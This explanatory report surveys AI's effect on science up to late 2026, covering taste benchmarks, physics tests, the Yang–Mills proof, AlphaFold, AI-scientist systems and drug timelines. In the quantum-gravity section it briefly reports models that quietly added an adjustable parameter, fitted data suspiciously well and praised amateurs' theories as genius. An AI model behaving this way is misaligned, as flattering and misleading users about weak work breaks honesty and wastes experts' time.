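Models can also easily fail the test for reasons that have little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to judge it mainly by how well it answered, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs, or about three more correct answers. Nobody carried out the studies, so the answer counted as correct is the one a confident researcher preferred. The researchers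 had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round. A commenter on the online post announcing *TASTE* doubted that this gave either people or models enough to form a considered opinion.

TASTE is good evidence that current models can't replace these researchers at this task. It provides little evidence about biology or physics, where a proposal can rest on a long record of similar experiments, and even less about whether models or researchers would be better at picking the studies that turn out to matter.

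### Better experiments, weaker questions

AI does much better once somebody else has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. On eight problems from AI research, each model could only describe experiments, which a separate AI coded and ran, so programming skill gave no advantage. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

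The score compares how much computing each side needed:

multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed to reach the same result

The multiplier is the time an expert needs divided by the time the model needs, so if an expert needs 40 hours on a chip and the model needs 20, it is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, so recent models have improved mostly by reaching a good answer sooner.

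This is a real part of taste, and AI now exceeds experts at it on these problems. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick, clear feedback. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chasm between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and these problems fall on the verifiable side, which favours AI. A biologist who waits six months for each result gets far fewer chances to correct a poor choice.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where feedback is poor. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of the subject, without knowing which were his. The graders judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important.

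GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design only 9% of the time. Models released in 2026 mostly beat them, and the Chinese news site DoNews reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 93% of the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history splits otherwise similar people into groups. DoNews reports that only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on the importance of the question. No OpenAI model won half its comparisons on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models.

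Snyder's highly cited papers contain some of the best questions of a long career, and most political scientists' questions would presumably lose to them too. Hall and Myers also found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. If the grades were random, though, every model would win about half the time. Win rates below that suggest that graders share some standard, though it may be mainly the AI graders who do.

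### Questions that change a field

None of these tests measures whether AI can think of a question that changes what a field works on. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the trial mentioned earlier, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished mathematics problems. They consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things, but in June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI does this. They therefore tested only proofs, and planned a similar process for their next set of problems.

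*IdeaTaste*, which appeared five months later, is a step towards such an experiment because it lets the model choose the problem, but it rewards agreement with what a field did within eight months. A 1983 proposal to look for more crystals with fivefold symmetry would have scored badly, because it matched almost nothing that other people were doing. Mathematicians could run a fair test by asking models for definitions and conjectures now and seeing which ones people use in ten years, but the results would come after the early 2030s.

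The evidence so far suggests that taste isn't a single ability that humans have and machines can't acquire. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, AI designed experiments better than the experts did where feedback was quick. A small model learned part of scientists' taste in hypotheses from about 20,000 choices. Current models still seem worse than good researchers at judging proposals and choosing questions, and the rerun of TASTE gives no sign that this gap closes by itself as models improve. It seems more likely that developers haven't yet taught these skills well than that models can't learn them. Nobody has a measurement that could support either conclusion about the rare questions that redirect a field.

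Developers will need records of which ideas succeeded and which failed. Bisht and colleagues propose a central register in which researchers would enter every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. Over time, researchers could use the register to measure how good AI's taste is and to train it. A register opened in 2027 could hold thousands of results from computer science by 2030, but very few from clinical trials.

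## Theoretical physics, where many answers cannot be checked

Physicists can check a calculation almost as reliably as mathematicians check a proof. But before they can calculate anything, somebody has to propose a theory and decide which questions to study with it. Afterwards, experiments have to show whether the theory describes nature correctly, and for some of the deepest theories nobody knows how to run such experiments.

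### Fifty unpublished calculations

In the spring of 2026, the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju gave a leading AI model a problem that he had solved but never published, so the model couldn't have read the answer. It got the problem wrong but did better than he expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Raju and his colleagues then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test, which has 50 problems on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

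One problem is to determine when a certain kind of black hole begins to give back the information that fell into it. A published paper had answered a similar question in five-dimensional spacetime, so a solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

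| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's attempts with web search cost $116 in all, or about $2.33 per problem. Each agent had only one run, so small differences mean little. Astra and Opus did nearly as well offline, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers, so they have probably memorised much of the literature.

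At first Astra's score looked closer to 90%. When the researchers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and the specialists found that it was right. So perhaps four or five of the 50 expert answers were wrong. There may be others, since nobody had the same reason to recheck answers on which Astra and the expert agreed. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the wrong answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day. He told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on nearly all of them.

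No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Reasoning from an effect back to its cause in this way is a small case of abduction. The failure is only weak evidence of a wider difficulty with abduction, because it is one problem and its solution depends partly on a play on words.

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend a known result. Often the specialist had changed some details of a calculation in a recent paper. The test therefore starts after somebody has chosen a theory, thought of a good question and turned it into something to calculate. The researchers have found current agents poor at these earlier stages. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and agents seldom do this well.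 When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers formed these impressions by using the agents and say they can't quantify them.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents on 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research. In each task, an agent has to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. A pass requires meeting every essential criterion, so some of the failed papers may be mostly good. But the researchers who read the agents' work blamed loose reasoning and limited expert intuition more than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution.

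How much AI can speed up a physicist depends on how much of the work is calculation. In October, a Turkish physicist reported that Opus 5.5 had redone the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original work took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation, so the speedup was 200-fold, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, spends most of his time working out what to do, and says he may have done 95% of the work by the time he can start calculating. That would make p 0.05 in the bottleneck formula, so even instant calculation would speed him up by only about 5%.

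### A theory that physicists already trusted

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have used it successfully for decades with approximations and computer simulations. Quantum fields fluctuate at every scale, however small, and a naive calculation that includes all the fluctuations gives infinity. Physicists have recipes for removing the infinities, but nobody had proved that a consistent theory lay behind them. In this sense, mathematicians did not know whether Yang–Mills theory existed.

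The Millennium Prize problem, officially described in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, is to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap". On October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that its models had proved existence in four dimensions. The proof that experts then examined concerns the pure theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not the quarks they act on.

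At first, OpenAI let only five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, read the proof, according to *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026). Lean could not confirm that the proof's definitions described Yang–Mills theory, and it had no standard definition to compare them with. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that PhysLean, a project to put physics into Lean, does not yet define a quantum field theory.

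The committee therefore spent early November comparing the proof's definitions with the usual ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report the outcome in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work behind the construction.

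The committee's members had needed AI to digest the code and did not fully understand the proof when they released the Lean version on November 10, according to Ren Pingsheng's Chinese article *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Antipov's *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026) also reported that nobody could fully follow the proof. After complaints about secrecy, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25, marked as unassessed. Some critics say the official problem excludes the weak form of existence that the model proved, so calling the result half of the prize problem overstates it.

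The mass gap is still open. A theory has a gap if creating any disturbance in empty space takes at least some fixed amount of energy, Δ. The influence of one point on another at distance r then fades at least as fast as

e^(−Δr/ħc)

where ħc is a constant of nature. In simulations of the pure theory, the lightest particle has almost twice the mass of a proton. With a gap of that size, the influence would shrink about two-million-fold across the width of a proton. Without a gap it could fade far more slowly, as electric forces do, and a proof that the theory exists allows both possibilities.

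The gap is harder to prove because it depends on how the strong nuclear force behaves at larger distances. Gross won his Nobel Prize for helping to discover that this force weakens at short distances, where theorists can start with particles that hardly interact and add small corrections. At the distances that determine the gap, the force is strong and the corrections are no longer small.

Many physicists took the news calmly because accelerator experiments had persuaded them decades ago that the theory was right. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that few people worked on the existence problem because it seemed too difficult and not very urgent. For physics, the proof mostly confirms what people already assumed, though its methods could still be useful if they help someone prove the mass gap.

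The blogger had not expected AI to solve this problem next, because specialists disagreed about what would count as a solution. The committee overcame much of that difficulty by writing tests that a proof had to pass. Physicists can sometimes make a question checkable this way, but only if they know the theory well enough to say what a right answer would look like.

Even a checked proof can be about the wrong physics. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, has proposed a way to define the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, which are hard to represent on a grid. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* describes how GPT-6 Astra helped him turn the idea into a detailed proof. In the paper, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*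 (2026), Craig warns that checking a proof with the software Lean doesn't settle the physics, and he studies a simpler two-dimensional version to build confidence in the result.

### Quantum gravity

General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes the other forces. Both have passed every test so far, but physicists can't combine them into one theory that works at all scales, and they don't agree on what a solution would have to look like. String theory, the most popular candidate, allows something like 10^500 possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. Ren quotes Harlow as saying that nobody can hand over a Lean certificate that a given theory is the theory of quantum gravity.

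Experiments can't settle the question either. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong in collisions at about 10^16 trillion electronvolts, roughly 10^15 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. With magnets of the same strength, the radius of a circular collider grows in proportion to its energy. The Large Hadron Collider has a radius of 4.3 kilometres, so a collider that reached this energy would need a radius of about 400 light years. Physicists have proposed many indirect tests, but these have had little success so far.

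AI can still answer well-posed questions in this area. On November 17, Anthropic announced that Claude had answered two. The first goes back to 1983, when Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that, in a certain kind of theoretical universe, hot gas abruptly gives way to a black hole as the temperature rises. Physicists can study a similar change in a related theory without gravity. They had known since 2003 which calculation would show whether that change is sudden or gradual, but it was too laborious for anyone to finish. Several copies of Claude worked through each step independently, compared their answers, and found that the change is sudden.

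The second result sets an upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Claude found this limit using a method from the study of how densely spheres can pack. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

A paper that appeared on November 25 claims much more. Its author, a young Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity for a four-dimensional universe after months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens. Other physicists objected that the paper assumes or postpones the hardest steps, including showing that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity and reproduces ordinary gravity at large scales. The objections may be answerable, but specialists would have to argue them out one at a time.

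Such arguments take up experts' time, and AI makes them easy to start. A German physicist found that the number of papers about unified theories on Zenodo, a repository open to anyone, rose more than 300-fold in two years. Ren also describes amateurs who asked a model to test their ideas and found that it would slip in an adjustable number, fit the data suspiciously well and then praise the result as genius.

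Frank argues that AI can't anticipate what new experiments will find, and that scientists first had to observe most of what they try to explain. People can't anticipate such findings either. In quantum gravity, an AI with perfect taste might still be unable to show that its theory was the right one.

### More papers in high-energy theory

From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers to the high-energy theory section of arXiv, the site where they share papers before publication, than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8%. Ren gives these figures along with a chart from Understanding AI. At least a sixth of this year's papers are beyond what growth of 8% or less would have produced. The timing suggests AI is the main reason.

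The number of papers was always a poor measure of insight, and Raju's test shows why it is now a worse one. The test changed the details of published calculations, and physicists sometimes write what Chandra and colleagues call "incremental papers" in the same way. At $2.33 a problem, $1,000 would buy more than 400 such calculations, nearly all correct. A physicist could publish many of them without learning anything that would change the questions physicists ask. Many of the new papers are also roughly written, which adds to the overload that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

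### Whether calculation trains intuition

Leading physicists already hand over much of their calculation to AI. Juan Maldacena uses it to search the literature and do some calculations, and says more and more physicists find it useful for calculations that used to be too long. Karch keeps AI agents running almost 24 hours a day. Kagan-Kans thinks this could, at least for a while, free physicists to work in an older, more conceptual way. Chandra and colleagues similarly suggest that physicists may now need to "stop and think", reversing the quantum physics motto "shut up and calculate".

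The worry is about training, because people learn to think about physics by calculating. Reworking a recent paper with some details changed was a common first task for graduate students, because it taught them the literature and the techniques. Chandra and colleagues say supervisors should no longer set such problems unless everyone understands that the aim is practice. Ren says Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now.

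Chua's *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (2026) reports that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who uses AI agents even more heavily than Karch, told young physicists in March that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not". But in Anthropic's *vibe physics*, Schwartz doubts that AI can skip the intermediate steps to doing science on its own, and suggests that language models may need to go to graduate school too. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, welcomes AI for tuning a particle experiment but has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude. She is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she says that physicists need to work out what is enduring about their practice.

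Gross's own discovery gives some support to both sides. In the early 1970s he expected to show that no theory of this kind could have a force that weakens at short distances. Yang–Mills theory was the last important case to check. In 1973 he and his student Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, calculated how the strength of the force, g, changes as the energy rises and the distances get shorter. For the pure theory of the strong force, the answer to a first approximation is

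β(g) = −11g³ / 16π²

The minus sign means the force weakens, the opposite of what Gross had expected. Because of that sign, physicists accepted Yang–Mills theory as the explanation of the strong force.

An AI agent could do this calculation in minutes today, and that speed might have led to the discovery sooner. But somebody would still have had to ask for the calculation and see why the sign mattered. Gross presumably saw this at once partly because he had spent so long on the other cases. Some insights, such as Einstein's thought about a falling man, need far less calculation. Nobody has measured how much practice a physicist needs to develop intuition.

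Any loss would also appear later than the gain. A student who starts a doctorate in late 2026 will finish in about 2031, and most of the physicists who will lead the field in the early 2030s are already trained. They can use AI for calculation while keeping the intuition they formed without it.

### No recognised AI-led advance

As of early December 2026, physicists do not recognise any conceptual advance in their field as AI-led. Chandra and colleagues noted in October that agents had produced no breakthrough in theoretical physics, and Ren found no major AI-led discovery by December 4. This could be because agents have poor taste in problems, or because they have only recently become able to do such calculations reliably.

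Physicists can also be slow to recognise a good theory. When Yang presented his work with Mills at Princeton in 1954, Wolfgang Pauli repeatedly asked what mass the theory's particles had. Yang had no answer, because the equations seemed to require massless particles that nobody had seen. Physicists took about twenty years to work out how the theory could describe the nuclear forces. For the strong force, the answer depends on the mass gap, which nobody has yet proved.

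## What AI has changed in the laboratory sciences

People expect most of the benefits of faster science to come in medicine, biology and materials, where ideas must be tested in a laboratory before they can help anyone. The best evidence of AI's effect comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, because researchers there have had a powerful AI tool since 2021.

### What AlphaFold solved

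A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. In about fifty years, researchers worked out some 130,000 different structures, covering fewer than one in a thousand known proteins.

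Nobody can calculate a protein's shape by trying every possibility. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) repeats a 1969 estimate by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Trying them all at 10^13 a second would take more than 10^26 years.

Since 1994, teams have competed every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Judges score the predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, winners rarely averaged more than 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

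AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and many such clues together rule out most shapes. The program learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the developers then used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, and retrained the program on the archive plus its most confident predictions.

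*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that repeating the experiments behind the Protein Data Bank would cost around $19 billion. The archive is also unusually complete, because since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures to publish them. AlphaFold therefore owed its success to decades of experiments and a data-sharing rule, and few other fields have both.

### Five years of research with AlphaFold

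In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, and a year later for more than 200 million. Hill and Stein found that the rate of new experimental structures hardly changed afterward, though they had expected that experimenters might stop solving structures that a program could predict.

Crystallographers now use predicted protein structures as a starting point. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the beam in each direction, but loses some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein. A rough model of the protein's shape can make up for the loss. Researchers used to take that model from a similar protein already solved, which was little help with unfamiliar proteins. By early 2024, among structures with no solved relative and a reported starting model, more than half started from an AlphaFold prediction. This made one step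 easier but did not increase the total number of structures solved, presumably because researchers still have to produce the protein and grow the crystal.

AlphaFold did increase research that uses protein structures. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that had one, for which a prediction added little. Papers on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and this relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. One project that used AlphaFold was led by the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years trying to learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein led her team to suggest that it joins two other sperm proteins to form the complex that the egg protein recognises. Experiments supported the idea.

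A 40% rise in research on neglected proteins amounts to a much smaller rise in protein research overall. About 8% of the proteins in the sample already had a known structure, and each of these attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one. Unsolved proteins therefore accounted for roughly 40% to 55% of the papers. The tool made the step it performs thousands of times faster, but the total number of papers would have grown by only about a fifth, even if none of the extra work on unsolved proteins replaced work on solved ones.

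Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research within three years towards proteins whose shapes had been newly predicted. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein cite an American research programme's estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. They therefore think it more likely that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough than that biologists had already worked out the shape of every protein worth targeting. Before a company looks for a drug, somebody has to show in cells and animals that the protein helps cause a disease, and the pace of drug research depends on those experiments.

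In *AI in Science*, by contrast, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures, and that papers linked to it are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Google DeepMind supported the work, as Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses. The rise among users is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless other researchers submitted less, or the users were researchers whose output was already growing. Hill and Stein mention research by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold.

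Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers, or 5.1% more for whole laboratories. Under the bottleneck formula, gains of that size would result if AlphaFold took over 2% to 5% of the work.

### Four laboratory results from AI scientists

AlphaFold answers one kind of question. Newer systems propose hypotheses, choose experiments or interpret the results.

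| System | Subject | Who chose the question | Who proposed the answer | Who ran the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Dry macular degeneration, an eye disease | People | AI | People |
| Co-Scientist | Liver fibrosis | People | AI, with a geneticist | People |
| Co-Scientist | How DNA spreads between bacteria | People | People, and later AI independently | People, before they asked the AI |
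| A-Lab | New inorganic materials | People | Software | Robots |

Robin is a team of AI agents built by FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. In dry macular degeneration, people slowly lose their central vision as cells at the back of the eye stop working. These cells normally swallow debris shed by neighbouring light-sensing cells. Robin read the literature, proposed a treatment that would make the cells swallow more, and suggested drugs to try. People did the tests, and Robin analysed the data, proposed follow-up experiments and identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests in human retinal cells supported the approach.

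FutureHouse says that, as far as it knows, nobody had proposed this class of drugs for dry macular degeneration before. Some scientists online called the idea obvious in retrospect, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. FutureHouse said it was not yet a "move-37" moment. Both reactions seem fair, since the drug, cells and assay were all familiar, and Robin's contribution was to connect them.

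Google's Co-Scientist has several agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses under a scientist's direction. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring process that can lead to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis kills more than 1.4 million people a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Peltz's group tested 25 drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that imitate the organ, and some of the drugs Co-Scientist had suggested reduced the scarring. One of them, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer drug.

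Google DeepMind (2026) presents Co-Scientist as a remedy for a shortage of ideas, writing that finding the right hypothesis has become "a significant bottleneck for progress". But the abstract of Peltz's paper, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, attributes the lack of treatments to the poor quality of the available animal and laboratory models of the disease. If so, the organoids may have mattered as much as the AI, because they let the group find out cheaply which ideas were wrong.

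Ideas do seem to have been scarce in the bacterial case. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. After years of work, they found that the DNA travels in a shell that can attach to the tails of different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first within two days. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes this as an independent deduction. The task was somewhat easier than that description suggests, because Penadés's group had published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper Co-Scientist could read, and had narrowed the mystery down to a well-posed question. Even so, Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have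 saved years. His team would still have needed to do the experiments that showed it was true.

Neither system's published work contains a surprising theory. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses in the two main papers "largely straightforward": they propose that a given drug will work for a given disease. Nature Asia notes that further animal tests and clinical trials have to follow.

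At A-Lab, in the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. Software chooses the recipe and revises it if the attempt fails. In 2023 its developers announced that A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases, they argued, the product was a known compound that the software had mistaken for a new one with more regularly arranged atoms. In January 2026 the developers published a correction that revised their claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats A-Lab only as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together.

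A-Lab's robots ran day and night, which removed the delay that people usually blame for slow research. The mistake was in interpreting the results, which an experienced crystallographer would have done more slowly but probably correctly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that running physical experiments doesn't remove the risk of misreading their results.

It is hard to say how much time any of these systems saved. FutureHouse said that Robin's project went from conception to a submitted paper in two and a half months, but no comparable team tried to do the same without AI. Time savings are easier to see in calculation. The chemist Gabe Gomes told Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* that his group's software took half an hour over the kind of problem that had taken him more than a year as a graduate student. (One of his students had complained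 that half an hour was slow.)

### Are AI scientists built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues argue that systems like these are useful assistants but can't make discoveries alone, and that larger models won't change this. Their main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. An AI can look for materials that conduct lithium well, but someone first has to decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, stability, or the difficulty of making the material in a factory. People made that kind of decision in all four cases above.

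Ríos-García and co-workers studied more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Asking several models for ideas adds little variety, because leading models propose similar hypotheses, as Bisht and colleagues found in the experiment mentioned earlier. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

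Ríos-García and co-workers found that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in the agents' success, and the software built around it for only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that better software can't fix the failures. But the result also suggests that better models might, and models have improved quickly since then.

In a 2025 result that sceptics often quote, Doug Downey and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that 57 agents completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects only 1% of the time. The gap could come from compounding errors rather than a missing ability, since an agent with a 70% chance of success at each of thirteen tasks would complete all of them roughly 1% of the time (0.7^13). If the chance at each task rose to 95%, the agents would finish about half of the projects.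 Real tasks aren't independent, and an agent that can recover from mistakes does better than this, but modest gains in reliability could still greatly increase the number of projects completed.

Chemists rarely publish the adjustments that make a recipe work, so a model can't learn them by reading. In a test of AI agents that operate an atomic-force microscope, which scans a surface with a tiny probe, models that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably run the instrument well. A predicted material also has little value if nobody can make it. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other scientists had independently made 736 of them, about one in 3,000, by the time the predictions were published, and most of the others had never been tried. But Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the proposals and judged that the overwhelming majority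 were not new, could not be made with current methods or had no practical use.

Autonomy and acceleration are separate, though. King says that Adam, a robot he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, was the first machine to discover something new through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. It had done so by 2009, but biology did not speed up noticeably, because Adam could work on only one narrow kind of question. AlphaFold has no autonomy, yet nearly two million researchers have done work linked to it.

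### One AI-designed drug and the 2033 deadline

Rentosertib, developed by Insilico Medicine, is the best-known drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico chose the disease, and its software picked an enzyme called TNIK as the target and designed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of these molecules.

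| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | 2019 to early 2021 | 1.5 years |
| Safety tests and preparation for trials | 2021 to early 2022 | 1 year |
| First trials in healthy people | 2022 | 1 year |
| Trial in 71 patients | 2023 to 2024 | 1.5 years |

Insilico published the patient trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 people took the highest dose. Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, also did well in a mid-sized trial but failed in a large one in 2023. Regulators normally want a larger trial lasting about a year before they approve such a drug. In his August 2026 survey of the field, Jedlička still described AI's drug candidates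 as being in early trials.

Companies usually need three or four years to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests, so AI may have saved Insilico about two years. The trials took as long as they would have for any other drug.

Suppose an AI could immediately name the right molecule for any disease. The table works back from the end of 2033. The row for the average drug includes the five years of trials and one year of waiting assumed earlier, plus a year of animal safety tests. The other rows are rough guesses.

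| Kind of drug | Animal safety tests | Trials | Approval | Latest start for approval by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug for a slow disease | 1 year | 7 years | 1 year | End of 2024 |
| New drug, average | 1 year | 5 years | 1 year | End of 2026 |
| Existing drug, new use | None | 4 years | 1 year | End of 2028 |
| New drug for an urgent disease with quick results | 1 year | 2.5 years | 6 months | End of 2029 |

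A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from start to finish, so to be approved by the early 2030s, an average drug would have to exist already and succeed at the first attempt. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. New treatments for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's will miss that date unless they are in trials now. Exceptions are possible where many patients are dying and doctors can measure the benefit within weeks. Hill and Stein give the example of saquinavir, a drug against HIV. Biologists published the structure of its target in 1989, and American regulators approved the drug in 1995. The regulators had created faster procedures because of the AIDS epidemic, so institutions had caused part of the usual delay.

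So the modest suggestions from Robin and Co-Scientist, which reuse existing drugs, have a better chance of helping patients by 2033 than a new molecule does, however good it is. Even these drugs could miss that date. Dry macular degeneration progresses over years, so a trial of ripasudil would probably take longer than the four years in the table. The drug may also need a new formulation to reach the back of the eye.

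### Measuring the effect on science as a whole

The largest study is the one by James Evans and co-authors mentioned in the introduction, which covers 41.3 million papers and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Bisht and colleagues report its finding that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use reduced the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and their engagement with one another's work by 22%.

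Productive scientists may have taken up AI sooner, which is one reason a threefold difference in papers doesn't amount to a threefold acceleration. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched AlphaFold's users with researchers whose earlier careers were similar, and found a gain of only 2.5%. The two studies cover different tools, but the gap between their results suggests that such estimates depend heavily on the comparison group.

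Bisht and colleagues blame the narrowing on what they call the McNamara fallacy, the habit of considering only what one can measure. AI works best with plentiful data, so scientists who use it move towards subjects that already have it. However, the range of topics has shrunk only slightly, and the opposite has happened in structural biology.

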